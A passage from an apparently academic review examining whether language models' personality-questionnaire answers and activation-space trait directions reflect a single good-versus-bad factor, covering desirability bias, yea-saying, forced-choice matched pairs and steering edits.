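The result also isn't about the Big Five in particular, since the BFI-2 is only one of the 45 questionnaires. The leading dimension of the BFI-2 answers explained 30.4% of their variance, which suggests that something cuts across the traits. Each trait has 12 of the 60 statements, so if the traits were unrelated and every statement varied equally, no component could explain more than 20%, apart from chance correlations. But the statements did not vary equally, and chance correlations could matter because only 39 models answered every statement. Almost 70% of the variance also comes from other dimensions and noise, and the 30.4% figure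 doesn't show whether the leading dimension is evaluative.

Plisiecki and colleagues also report how many dimensions they retained for each questionnaire, but these counts are a poor guide to the number of real dimensions. For HEXACO, another personality inventory, their procedure kept 30 dimensions, the maximum possible with the 31 models that completed it. The 11 dimensions it kept for the BFI-2 are therefore weak evidence against a collapse.

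### Why the component is not simply good versus bad

One of the 45 questionnaires was the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which Paulhus designed to detect flattering self-descriptions. The main dimension along which the models' answers to the inventory differed correlated with the first component at 0.910. This dimension is not the inventory's usual score, its sign is arbitrary, and it holds only 30.2% of the variance in those answers. The correlation doesn't settle whether the first component reflects self-flattery. Models might differ on the inventory because some flatter themselves more, or because some won't answer as if they had a human life, since it asks about things like driving too fast. Questionnaires on empathy (0.946), mindfulness (0.938) and difficulties with emotions (0.930) correlated with the component even more strongly.

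Ratings of the statements themselves are more informative. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 statements on six properties, including how favourably agreeing with the statement would portray someone and how much it concerned inner life. For 289 of these statements, Plisiecki and colleagues could calculate how strongly models' answers correlated with the component. They then used all six ratings together to predict those correlations.

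The coefficient was −0.406 (95% interval −0.653 to −0.159) for desirability and 0.233 (0.054 to 0.413) for inner-life content. The intervals for the other four properties included zero. Models at the high end of the component therefore agree more readily with unflattering statements and with statements about feelings, sensations and thoughts. Inner-life content makes a difference even between equally desirable statements, so the component is not simply good versus bad.

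Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how closely statements followed the component (R² = 0.221), leaving most of it unexplained. This variation is between statements, so the result doesn't mean that desirability and inner life explain 22.1% of the differences between models.

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the inner-life result as a difference in how willing models are to claim experiences. It could also reflect a broader willingness to answer as a human being. One of the statements most closely tied to the component is about considering one's coworkers friends, which is about having a job as much as having feelings. The students rated how far each statement depended on human life, but they hardly agreed (α = 0.098), so the analysis can't separate the two interpretations.

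The models' scores don't group by developer. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models both to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human, but they note that such differences between one company's models make a deliberate policy less likely.

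### Yea-saying as a rival explanation

Plisiecki and colleagues support their interpretation with a second prompt, which asked the models to answer as a typical human. The variance between models fell by about 61%. They then scored each model from its original answers, giving more weight to the statements where disagreement between models had fallen most. This score correlated with the first component at 0.864, which they take as evidence that the component concerns human experience.

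But the score is an average of a model's answers with positive weights, and it doesn't reverse-score any statements, so a model that gives high numbers throughout gets a high score whatever the statements are about. We would therefore also expect this correlation if the component partly measured a tendency to give high numbers, which Meyer and colleagues found to account for most of the variation between models on Big Five items. It would help to recalculate the score with equal weights, because if the correlation stayed as high, the emphasis on human experience would be adding nothing.

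Seven of the ten statements with the strongest negative correlations with the component come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales. They include being hurt by criticism and being strongly affected by good news. The negative signs may reflect the questionnaire's numbering, because the standard BIS/BAS form uses 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If Plisiecki and colleagues did not reverse this numbering for the analysis, models that score high on the component agreed more with these statements, as they tend to with other emotional statements. At least 17 of the 20 statements with the strongest correlations in either direction would then be ones that high-scoring models endorse, which fits yea-saying as well as it fits claims of experience. A lean towards high numbers would not explain the BIS/BAS results in that case, because agreeing meant choosing a low number.

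Yea-saying can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why desirability and inner-life content predict the correlations. The component is probably a mixture, and its composition may depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked models to answer in terms of their own counterparts to human experiences, the first component still explained 41.3% of the variance. But the models' ranking on the score weighted towards human experience correlated only moderately with their ranking under the original prompt (ρ = 0.482).

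These tendencies would produce different correlations between Big Five statements. A model that denies having feelings will reject both "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" and "Is moody, has up and down mood swings", so it will appear calm but cold. A model that describes itself favorably will appear kind as well as calm. The table shows how pairs of BFI-2 statements should correlate across models if only one tendency affected the answers.

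| Pair of statements | Looking good | Agreeing with everything | Claiming inner experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| compassionate, moody | negative | positive | positive |
| compassionate, persistent | positive | positive | near zero |
| moody, persistent | negative | positive | near zero |

Real data will reflect all three tendencies as well as the traits themselves, so the test needs many statements of each type, rated separately for desirability and inner-life content. Plisiecki and colleagues have published the answers of all 50 models, including their answers to the BFI-2. A general evaluative factor would have to account for most of the correlation between traits after the analysis controls for yea-saying and claims of experience.

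## How much of the skew survives when the choices are equally desirable?

On a rating scale, someone who wants to make a good impression can give the top rating to every desirable statement. For example, they can appear both conscientious and outgoing by giving it to "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily". On a forced-choice questionnaire, they see these two statements side by side and have to choose the one that describes them more accurately. Okada and colleagues estimate that the two are equally desirable, at 8.07 on a scale from 1 to 9, so wanting to look good gives no reason to prefer either.

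Matching the choices on desirability is essential. If "Make friends easily" were paired with "Shirk my duties", which scores 1.03, the flattering answer would be as obvious as it is on a rating scale.

Forced choice also prevents yea-saying, because a model can't agree with both statements. A model could still tend to pick the statement on the left, so Okada and colleagues randomised the sides.

Making a model choose between statements, known as forced choice, does not by itself make its answers less flattering. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared forced choice with ratings in six models. According to Okada and colleagues' summary, forced choice was less sensitive to temperature and better at telling models apart. But a model that always picked the more flattering statement would also give stable answers at any temperature.

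Having a model choose between options instead of rating them does not always change how traits relate to other answers. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios. It either chose one of three strategies for handling emotions or rated how likely it was to use each. Every significant correlation between a trait and a strategy had the same direction in both formats.

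### From choices to trait scores

The simplest way to score forced choices is to give a point to the trait that the chosen statement describes. With 30 pairs of favourable statements, every respondent gets 30 points, shared among the five traits. The total is the same however desirable the respondent's personality is, and anyone who scores higher on agreeableness must score lower on at least one other trait.

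Such constant-sum scores distort the correlations between traits. The sum of five standardised scores has a variance of 5 + 20*r*, where *r* is their average correlation. Because the sum is constant, its variance is 0, so *r* must be −0.25. This holds whether the underlying traits are unrelated or correlate at 0.9. A researcher looking for a general factor in these scores would find negative correlations created by the scoring.

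Thurstonian scoring, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, is meant to avoid this. It assumes that each statement has a utility for the respondent, meaning how strongly it appeals as a self-description, and that the answer depends on the difference between the two utilities. Okada and colleagues set the utility to *aθ*, where *θ* is the respondent's level on the trait and *a* is how strongly the statement depends on that trait. For unfavourably keyed statements, such as "Shirk my duties" for conscientiousness, *a* is negative. The comparison is then

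*η* = (*a*ᵣ*θ*ᵣ − *a*ₗ*θ*ₗ) / √2

where the subscripts stand for the right-hand and left-hand statements. Dividing by √2 keeps the spread of *η* similar to that of a single statement's utility.

The respondent doesn't just pick a side but answers from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is), with 4 for "about the same". *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) had already used this graded format with language models, citing evidence that it is more reliable than a plain choice. The probability of an answer of at least *k* is

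P(*Y* ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*κ*ₖ − *η*))

where *κ*ₖ is the threshold for that answer.

Suppose the left statement is about chores, the right one is about making friends, and *a* is 1 for both. A persona with conscientiousness of 1 and extraversion of −0.5 has *η* = −1.06, which favours the left statement. If the threshold for an answer of 5 is 0.5, the persona has a 17% chance of leaning towards the right statement. The scoring software uses many such answers to estimate the trait levels, the strength of each statement and the thresholds together.

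Now suppose the persona tries to impress by raising both trait levels by 1, to 2 and 0.5. This leaves *η* at −1.06, so the exaggeration has no effect on the answer.

### Nine models asked to be honest and then to impress

Okada and colleagues started with 98 IPIP statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every statement 30 times, and each statement's score was the average of its 60 ratings. As a check, the two models also rated 100 personality adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. This is good evidence that the models can predict what people find desirable, although the check used single words rather than the statements themselves.

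An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements. Each pair combines two different traits, every combination of traits appears three times, and each trait appears in 12 pairs. The two statements in a pair differ in desirability by 0.03 points on average and 0.18 at most. The table shows five of the pairs.

| First statement | Second statement | Traits | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others | Remain calm under pressure | agreeableness, neuroticism | 9.00, 9.00 |
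| Get chores done right away | Make friends easily | conscientiousness, extraversion | 8.07, 8.07 |
| Am the life of the party | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy | extraversion, openness | 6.47, 6.45 |
| Don't talk a lot | Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists | extraversion, openness | 4.98, 4.90 |
| Get back at others | Shirk my duties | agreeableness, conscientiousness | 1.03, 1.03 |

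These desirability scores are for adults in general. An applicant for an accounting job might well think a statement about chores is more impressive than one about friends, so the pairs may be less closely matched in desirability when the prompt describes a particular audience.

The experiment used three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5). Each model played the same 50 personas. Each persona had five sentences, one per trait, that described the trait's level with adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely".

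Each persona answered the 30 pairs and also rated the same 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale. It did both tasks twice, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give "a really good impression". This method is called instructed faking, and the instructions follow a 1997 study of people by Adrian Furnham.

To measure the effect, Okada and colleagues subtracted each persona's honest trait score from its faked one. The effect size is

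*d*_z = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a more desirable score. The denominator is the spread of the shifts, not of the traits. If the personas move by 0.6 on average and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, *d*_z is 2. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the same average movement gives only 0.5. These values therefore can't be compared with the 1.20 human standard deviations by which GPT-4's answers shifted in the batch experiment.

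Every model shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits when it gave ratings, and the effects were consistently large. The effects were much smaller, and often close to zero, with matched pairs. Okada and colleagues call an effect negligible up to 0.2 and advise against using a format when it exceeds 0.5. Most models' average effect across traits was above 0.5 with ratings and typically fell below it with matched pairs. The average fell for every model, but for some it stayed above 0.2.

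An estimate close to zero doesn't rule out a small shift. With 50 personas, a paired test at the 5% level reaches significance only if the observed *d*_z is above about 0.28, and it would miss a true effect of 0.2 about seven times in ten. Noisier trait scores also lower *d*_z, because noise widens the spread of the shifts without changing their average. But noise is unlikely to explain most of the reduction, because the average honest and faked profiles that Okada and colleagues plot for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also much closer together with matched pairs.

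A format could also remove the shift by failing to measure the traits. To check for this, Okada and colleagues correlated the estimated traits with the levels they had written into the personas. Ratings often recovered these levels better, but with matched pairs most models still reached a correlation of at least 0.50, which the researchers consider acceptable. The comparison slightly favors ratings, because they supplied 60 answers per questionnaire and the pairs supplied 30.

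These recovery figures come from the honest condition, so they don't show whether answers still distinguish the personas when a model is told to impress. If both statements are equally flattering, the model might answer "about the same" every time, which would give all 50 personas much the same flat profile. The average shift would still be close to zero, because the researchers drew the trait levels from a distribution centred on zero and the average persona was already close to flat. Recovery under the instruction to impress would show whether this happened.

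### Does asking for honesty remove the skew?

The experiment measures how much more flattering the answers become when the prompt asks for flattery. Because it subtracts the honest answers, it doesn't measure any skew already present in them. This research began with that skew, since GPT-4 described itself as kind and calm without being told to make a good impression.

There is reason to expect some skew in the honest condition, because both instructions begin by announcing a personality questionnaire, and such an announcement alone shifted GPT-4's answers in the earlier experiment. The personas probably limit the effect, because a prompt that describes the model as extremely irritable clearly supports an unflattering answer.

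The average honest scores can't settle the question because their zero point is set from the honest and faked questionnaires together, so a zero doesn't mean an unbiased answer. Comparing the raw ratings with what independent judges would expect from each description would be more informative.

Evidence from political surveys suggests that asking a model to be sincere is not enough to remove the skew. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini answer ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Each model answered as 5,441 simulated people with different ages, party loyalties and other characteristics. The researchers compared the distribution of these answers with that of the real respondents.

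They used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the distance between the two distributions, but it doesn't give the direction of the difference. They therefore also used a signed gap, which shows whether the simulated answers lean towards the more desirable option. Using both guards against mistaking any improvement in realism for a reduction in that lean.

Neither a preamble that encouraged sincerity nor a prompt that encouraged analytical reasoning brought a systematic benefit. Reversing the meaning of the questions gave mixed results. This resembles the findings for personality items. Salecha said in the Stanford HAI interview that reverse-keying was the only change that helped there, and that it didn't help very much.

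Rewording worked better. Chapala and colleagues asked what "this respondent" would think, replaced some evaluative words with neutral ones and relabelled several answer options. Two of the three models then gave answers closer to those of real people. But the study used only ten questions, and when the researchers treated these as a sample from a larger set, most of the average improvements were too uncertain to extend to other questions.

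When Chapala and colleagues tested the third-person wording without the other changes, it reliably reduced both measures for Llama 3.1 8B and the signed gap for GPT-4.1-mini.

Two things limit what this implies for personality tests. On all nine questions where one answer was clearly more desirable, that answer was also more left-leaning, so the gap may partly reflect political lean. Third-person wording also suits a simulated voter better than a self-report, because asking Claude what another respondent would say is different from asking how Claude describes itself.

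### Why equally desirable pairs can hide a general factor

A shift that all personas share has no effect on the correlations between traits, so the smaller average shift in the matched pairs can't show that the good-versus-bad dimension was an artefact of rating scales.

A more basic problem is that, once neuroticism is reversed into emotional stability, the two statements in every pair point the same way, either both towards the desirable end of their traits or both away from it. In 18 of the 30 pairs, agreeing with the statements raises both traits or lowers both. In the other 12, agreeing raises one trait and lowers the other, but one of the two is always neuroticism. Matching the statements on desirability makes this almost inevitable, since a statement about being kind is rarely as desirable as one about being lazy.

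As a result, the pairs contain little information about how good a persona is overall. For example, one persona might be very kind, organised, outgoing, curious and calm, and another equally far towards the opposite end on all five traits. If asked to compare "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", the first would find both accurate and the second would find both inaccurate, so both would answer "about the same".

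The equation for *η* gives the same result. If all statements depend equally strongly on their traits, adding the same amount to all five traits changes no answer. The cancellation that removes flattery therefore also removes any real general difference between personas, and Thurstonian scoring can't restore information that the answers don't contain. In practice, some statements depend more strongly on their traits than others, so the answers do contain some information about the overall level. But this is a weak basis for measuring a general factor.

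The recovery of the personas' traits doesn't answer this objection. Okada and colleagues drew the trait levels from a distribution with the correlations that van der Linden and colleagues found in people. With neuroticism reversed, these correlations average 0.31, so a persona's average level across the five traits accounts for about 45% of the variance in its trait levels, by the formula (1 + 4*r*)/5.

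Suppose the matched pairs recovered everything except that average level, with no noise. What remained of each trait would have 55% of the original variance and would correlate with the full trait at √0.55, or about 0.74. Okada and colleagues classify 0.70 and above as strong recovery, so recovery could count as strong even if the whole general dimension were lost. Recovery clearly above 0.74 would be evidence that the pairs had captured some of that dimension.

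The study doesn't estimate correlations between traits in the models' answers, and its scoring model starts by assuming that the five traits are independent. Correlations between the estimated scores would be hard to interpret. With ratings, the scores would partly reproduce the human correlations built into the personas. With matched pairs, the missing average level would pull the correlations towards −0.25, much as it does with simple totals.

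A better test would use ratings from personas with uncorrelated trait levels, like the 32 that Serapio-García and colleagues described. Any correlation in the honest answers would then have to come from the model or the questionnaire. Neutrally worded statements would help separate those two sources, as they did in people, because they make flattery harder without forcing a comparison. Forced-choice pairs could also measure a persona's overall level if each pair combined a favourable statement with an unfavourable one, but the flattering answer would then be obvious again.

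## Is there one good-versus-bad direction inside the model?

With openly available models, researchers can go beyond questionnaire answers and measure how the model's internal state differs between, for example, kind and unkind text. If the Big Five were a single good-versus-bad dimension in these models, the difference between kind and unkind text should closely resemble the corresponding differences for tidiness and calm.

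### How text becomes a direction

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, so we can think of it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

To find a direction for agreeableness, a researcher runs many agreeable and disagreeable texts through the model and averages the activations for each set. The direction is the difference between the averages:

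*d* = *μ*(high) − *μ*(low)

Features that are equally common in both sets cancel out, but all others stay in the direction, even those unrelated to agreeableness.

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(*d*₁, *d*₂) = (*d*₁ · *d*₂) / (‖*d*₁‖ ‖*d*₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions point the same way, −1 means they point opposite ways, and 0 means they are at right angles, or orthogonal. If the agreeableness and conscientiousness directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving the model one step along the first also moves it 0.3 of a step along the second.

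Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even the directions for unrelated traits can have larger cosines.

### A large shared component

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, computed such directions from the BIG5-CHAT dialogues, using 5,000 high and 5,000 low examples per trait. They took the activations at the last token of each example and calculated a direction at each layer. They then combined the layers, giving more weight to those that best separated high from low.

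Their agreeableness direction has cosines of 0.334 with conscientiousness, 0.246 with extraversion, 0.373 with openness, and −0.554 with neuroticism. The table shows all ten cosines, with neuroticism reversed to emotional stability.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | | |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | |
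| Emotional stability | 0.554 | 0.411 | 0.456 | 0.479 |

The cosines between the five trait directions are all positive, as we would expect if the model had a good-versus-bad direction, and they average 0.39. The first principal component of the cosine matrix accounts for 52% of the total, compared with 20% if the five directions were orthogonal. All five traits load on it in the desirable direction, with loadings from 0.54 for conscientiousness to 0.82 for openness and emotional stability.

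One direction is still far from enough to describe all five traits. It covers about two thirds of the squared length of the openness and emotional stability directions, but only 29% of the conscientiousness direction. A second component accounts for another 21% and separates extraversion and openness from agreeableness and conscientiousness, much like the two broad factors Digman found in people.

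The matrix also doesn't fit a single factor. If it did, splitting any four traits into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' similarities would give the same product for all three possible splits. For agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, the products are 0.228, 0.082 and 0.013. They differ mainly because extraversion is close to openness but almost orthogonal to conscientiousness.

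Bhandari and colleagues don't name the model behind these cosines, but they report a principal component analysis for four models. The first component accounts for 50–56% of the variance and the first three for more than 90%. They conclude from this that the traits share a low-dimensional space. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of the five directions. That leaves at most four dimensions, so three components would hold 75% of the variance even if the traits were unrelated. Analyzing the cosines above in the same way, with neuroticism in its original direction, gives 50% for the first component and 27% for the second, close to the published figures.

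### Nearly orthogonal directions in another study

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, got a different result with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model. They had it answer the 50-item IPIP form as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain each answer. They used the answers to score each character's traits and the explanations to describe the character. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered ten ordinary questions in line with each description.

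For each trait, they used linear regression to find the weights that best predict the score from the activations:

*s* = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *s* is the trait score, *a* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant and the weights *w* are the trait's direction. The directions for different traits were nearly orthogonal. They also separated adjectives that describe high and low levels of a trait, so they captured something about personality beyond the questionnaire.

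*Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024) computed a separate direction for each of 179 traits, from "amiable" to "murderous". Allbert and colleagues told an uncensored Llama 3 8B to act out each trait, then subtracted its average activations under neutral prompts. They also described five principal components of the 179 directions. Frising and Balcells contrast their own result with this study, which they say posits a single global personality direction, but that isn't a good description of it.

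The first component looks partly evaluative. "Neglectful", "apathetic" and "irresponsible" are at one end, and "strategic thinker", "planner" and "trustworthy" are near the other. But "murderous" and "torturous" aren't among the ten traits listed at the bad end, as they should be if the component were simply good versus bad. They are at one end of the fifth component, and the other end includes "arrogant" and "perfectionist". The third component runs from "timid" and "shy" to "vengeful" and "bold", and neither end is clearly the good one.

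### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Source of trait differences | Calculation | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | five models, 4 to 24 billion parameters | dialogues labelled high or low | difference between averages | weighted mixture |
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | 406 fictional characters | regression | each layer separately |
| Allbert and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | instructions to act out a trait | difference between averages | layer 18 |

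The choice of layer probably isn't the reason, because Frising and Balcells found the same pattern at other layers as at layer 18, which they plot. Model size could matter, since no study in the table computed differences between averages for a 70-billion-parameter model. But the first component's share was similar in models from three developers and didn't shrink between 8 and 24 billion parameters.

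The calculation is a more likely reason, because the two methods can give different cosines for the same activations. Suppose a model stores kindness as one number and tidiness as another, and the two traits correlate at 0.2 across characters. Kind characters are then slightly tidier, so the difference between averages is (1, 0.2) for kindness and (0.2, 1) for tidiness. These directions have a cosine of 0.38, about the average in the table of cosines above. Regression finds the weights that predict each trait from both numbers together, which are (1, 0) for kindness and (0, 1) for tidiness. Those directions have a cosine of 0.

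Regression can also hide a direction that the traits share. Suppose the model represents kindness as (1, 0, 1) and tidiness as (0, 1, 1), so both raise the third number, and the traits are uncorrelated across characters. The difference between averages recovers these directions, which have a cosine of 0.5. To predict kindness regardless of tidiness, regression has to offset what tidiness adds to the third number. The regression directions are proportional to (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1), and their cosine is −0.5. Nearly orthogonal regression directions therefore don't rule out a shared good-versus-bad direction.

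The examples are cleaner than the actual study. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting, which removes much of the variation that regression uses to tell the traits apart. Averaging also leaves very little data, because a score based on ten statements rated from 1 to 5 can take only 41 values. Each regression therefore probably had no more than 41 points from which to estimate 8,192 weights. Noise in the weights would push the cosines between traits towards zero.

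Splitting the characters into two halves and computing each trait's direction once from each half would show how much this matters. If the two kindness directions had a cosine of only 0.5 with each other, and so did the two tidiness directions, an observed cosine of 0.2 between kindness and tidiness would suggest a true cosine of about 0.4.

The method can also affect which directions researchers find. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) fitted classifiers with a penalty on large weights, a common precaution against overfitting, and suggest that the penalty can distort the resulting direction. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), a training method that accounts for previously added traits made five overlapping Big Five directions nearly orthogonal. Orthogonality can therefore come from the researcher's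 method rather than from the original model.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as orthogonal. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe their trait directions as approximately orthogonal, although "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.60. They suggest these two directions are similar because texts about anxious people often mention poor attention or clumsiness. Another possible reason is that both traits are undesirable.

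### Trait differences and pleasantness

Text from organised, curious and calm speakers is usually more pleasant to read than text from careless, narrow-minded and anxious ones. Directions computed from such text may therefore contain both the trait and a general difference in pleasantness. Bhandari and colleagues publish a sample reply that seems to show both. When they steered Llama 3 8B away from conscientiousness, the speaker in the reply decided to play video games instead of writing an essay, but also complained of hating essays and of a hurting brain.

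A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let the direction for trait *k* be

*d*ₖ = *t*ₖ + *p*ₖ*q*

where *t*ₖ is specific to the trait, *q* is a direction for pleasantness, and *p*ₖ is how much more pleasant the high-trait text is. If *q* and all the trait-specific parts have length 1 and are orthogonal, the cosine between two traits is

*p*ⱼ*p*ₖ / √((1 + *p*ⱼ²)(1 + *p*ₖ²))

With *p* = 0.8 for both traits, the cosine is 0.39, the same as the average for Bhandari and colleagues. A pleasantness difference somewhat smaller than the trait difference would therefore be enough to produce that average, even if the traits had nothing else in common. For neuroticism, *p* is negative, which would explain why its cosines with the other four traits are negative. But pleasantness alone can't explain why extraversion has a cosine of 0.682 with openness and only 0.036 with conscientiousness.

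The closest measurement of this confound uses word vectors rather than model activations. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) used GloVe, which assigns each word a fixed list of 300 numbers. He estimated a pleasantness direction from people's ratings of 13,915 words, and a direction for each Big Five trait from the wording of 300 questionnaire statements.

Conscientiousness had the highest cosine with the pleasantness direction (0.42), followed by openness, agreeableness, extraversion and neuroticism. The agreeableness result is unreliable because its fit wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27). Two traits that each had a cosine of 0.42 with pleasantness, and nothing else in common, would have a cosine of about 0.18 with each other. If model activations behaved similarly, pleasantness would explain some of the overlap in Bhandari and colleagues' results,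 but less than half of the average overlap.

Agreement is another possible confound. In one set-up, Blas and colleagues filled in the model's answer, "Yes" or "No", after each personality statement. Classifiers then separated high-trait from low-trait examples perfectly every time, which Blas and colleagues attribute to those two words. Directions computed from such examples could all include the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. This would make the neuroticism direction more similar to those of the other traits, but Bhandari and colleagues found that it pointed away from them, so pleasantness fits their result better.

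### Matching the examples on desirability

To separate a trait from its desirability, researchers need both flattering and unflattering descriptions of people high and low in the trait. For conscientiousness, the four kinds of description could be as follows.

| | Flattering | Unflattering |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | methodical | rigid |
| Low conscientiousness | spontaneous | careless |

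Comparing texts about methodical people with texts about careless ones mixes the trait with its desirability. A researcher should instead subtract spontaneous from methodical (both flattering) and careless from rigid (both unflattering), then average the two differences. Desirability cancels out if raters find the two texts in each pair equally flattering. The texts should also match in topic and length. The same procedure should work for the other four traits, although flattering descriptions of disagreeable people, such as "frank", may be harder to write.

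If the average cosine fell from 0.39 to nearly zero with matched text, the shared direction in the original data would have come mostly from desirability. An unchanged cosine would mean that the traits share something else.

Researchers can also use the same four texts to find a direction for desirability, by subtracting rigid from methodical and careless from spontaneous. They could do this separately for each of the five traits and check whether the resulting directions agree. They could also compare the desirability direction with one from text that isn't about people, such as descriptions of good and bad meals. If the two were nearly identical, the supposed evaluative factor of personality would be little more than positive or negative sentiment.

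None of the activation studies above used such a control. The groups that Allbert and colleagues found among their 179 traits offer a rough substitute, because the list includes both flattering and unflattering words for similar behaviour. "Organized" and "methodical" fell into the same group as "rigid thinker", and "confident" and "determined" fell in with "manipulative" and "dishonest". These groupings follow content rather than desirability. But "greedy", "lustful" and "murderous" shared a group with other very undesirable traits, although they describe quite different behaviour. Both content and desirability seem to matter, at least in this model.

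### From a shared direction to questionnaire answers

A shared direction would show that the model represents the desirable ends of different traits similarly, which would make a general evaluative factor in its self-reports more plausible. But the directions come from text about many speakers and characters, and the model may not use them when it answers questions about itself.

Researchers could test this by repeating Salecha and colleagues' batch experiment with an open model. They would compute a desirability direction from matched text, then compare the model's activations along that direction when it rates "Get upset easily" alone and in a batch of twenty statements. If the direction contributes to the skew, the activations should be closer to the desirable end in the larger batch, and removing the direction should make the answers less flattering. Even these results would not establish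 a motive, since the model could use the same direction to describe anyone favourably.

Cosines can't replace this test, because they measure how closely the traits' directions align, not where the model's own answers fall along them. A model whose five directions were identical could still rate itself at the midpoint on every trait. The cosines within one model also don't determine how trait scores correlate across models.

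Even if traits had separate directions inside the model, those directions could have overlapping effects on behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five directions for traits such as autonomy and persistence were almost orthogonal, with no cosine above 0.086, yet adding them to the model's activations changed behaviour in overlapping ways. Later layers can turn different internal changes into similar output, so the only way to find out whether traits change together is to change one and measure the others.

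## When one trait is edited, do the others move as a single dimension predicts?

Researchers can edit a trait by training a model further, or by adding the trait's direction, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it writes. If the five traits are one good-versus-bad dimension, an edit that makes a model kinder should also make it more organised, outgoing, curious and calm. The size of these changes matters as well as their direction, because an edit can shift other traits slightly for reasons unrelated to a general factor.

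### How far the other traits should move

The one-factor equation, *T*ₖ = *λ*ₖ*g* + *u*ₖ, describes how respondents differ. To apply it to an edit, we must also assume that *g* is something inside a single model that the edit can change.

Suppose an edit raises *g* by *δ* and leaves every *u* alone. Trait *i* then rises by *λ*ᵢ*δ* and trait *j* by *λ*ⱼ*δ*, so

Δⱼ / Δᵢ = *λ*ⱼ / *λ*ᵢ

If the edit changes only *u*ᵢ, trait *i* moves and no other trait does. An edit can also do some of each. If a share *s* of the change in the target trait comes through *g*, then

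Δⱼ = *s* (*λ*ⱼ / *λ*ᵢ) Δᵢ

Human correlations suggest another prediction. People who score one standard deviation above average on trait *i* score, on average, *r*ᵢⱼ standard deviations above average on trait *j*, where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two traits. If edits followed this pattern, an edit that moved trait *i* by Δᵢ standard deviations would move trait *j* by *r*ᵢⱼΔᵢ.

The table shows these cases for an edit that raises agreeableness by 0.8 standard deviations. It uses invented loadings of 0.8 for agreeableness, 0.7 for conscientiousness and emotional stability, and 0.5 for extraversion and openness.

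| The edit acts on | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the general factor | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| agreeableness alone | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half of each | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| traits as they correlate | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The last row assumes that a single factor produces the correlations, which isn't true of people. For example, if making a model more curious changed its other traits in line with the correlations in Bäckström and Björklund's sample, the model would become much more outgoing but hardly any tidier.

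If there is a single factor, any two unedited traits should move in the same ratio whichever other trait is edited. With the loadings above, conscientiousness should move 1.4 times as far as extraversion, whether the edit targets agreeableness, openness or emotional stability. The share *s* cancels out of this ratio, so the check works even when an edit also changes something specific to its target.

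Researchers can also swap which trait they edit and which they only measure. They would measure how far tidiness moves per unit of kindness when they edit kindness, then how far kindness moves per unit of tidiness when they edit tidiness, and multiply the two ratios. The product is 1 if both edits act only through *g*. If the edits reproduce human correlations, the product is *r*², or about 0.1 for the average human correlation of 0.31.

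### Steering with overlapping and orthogonal vectors

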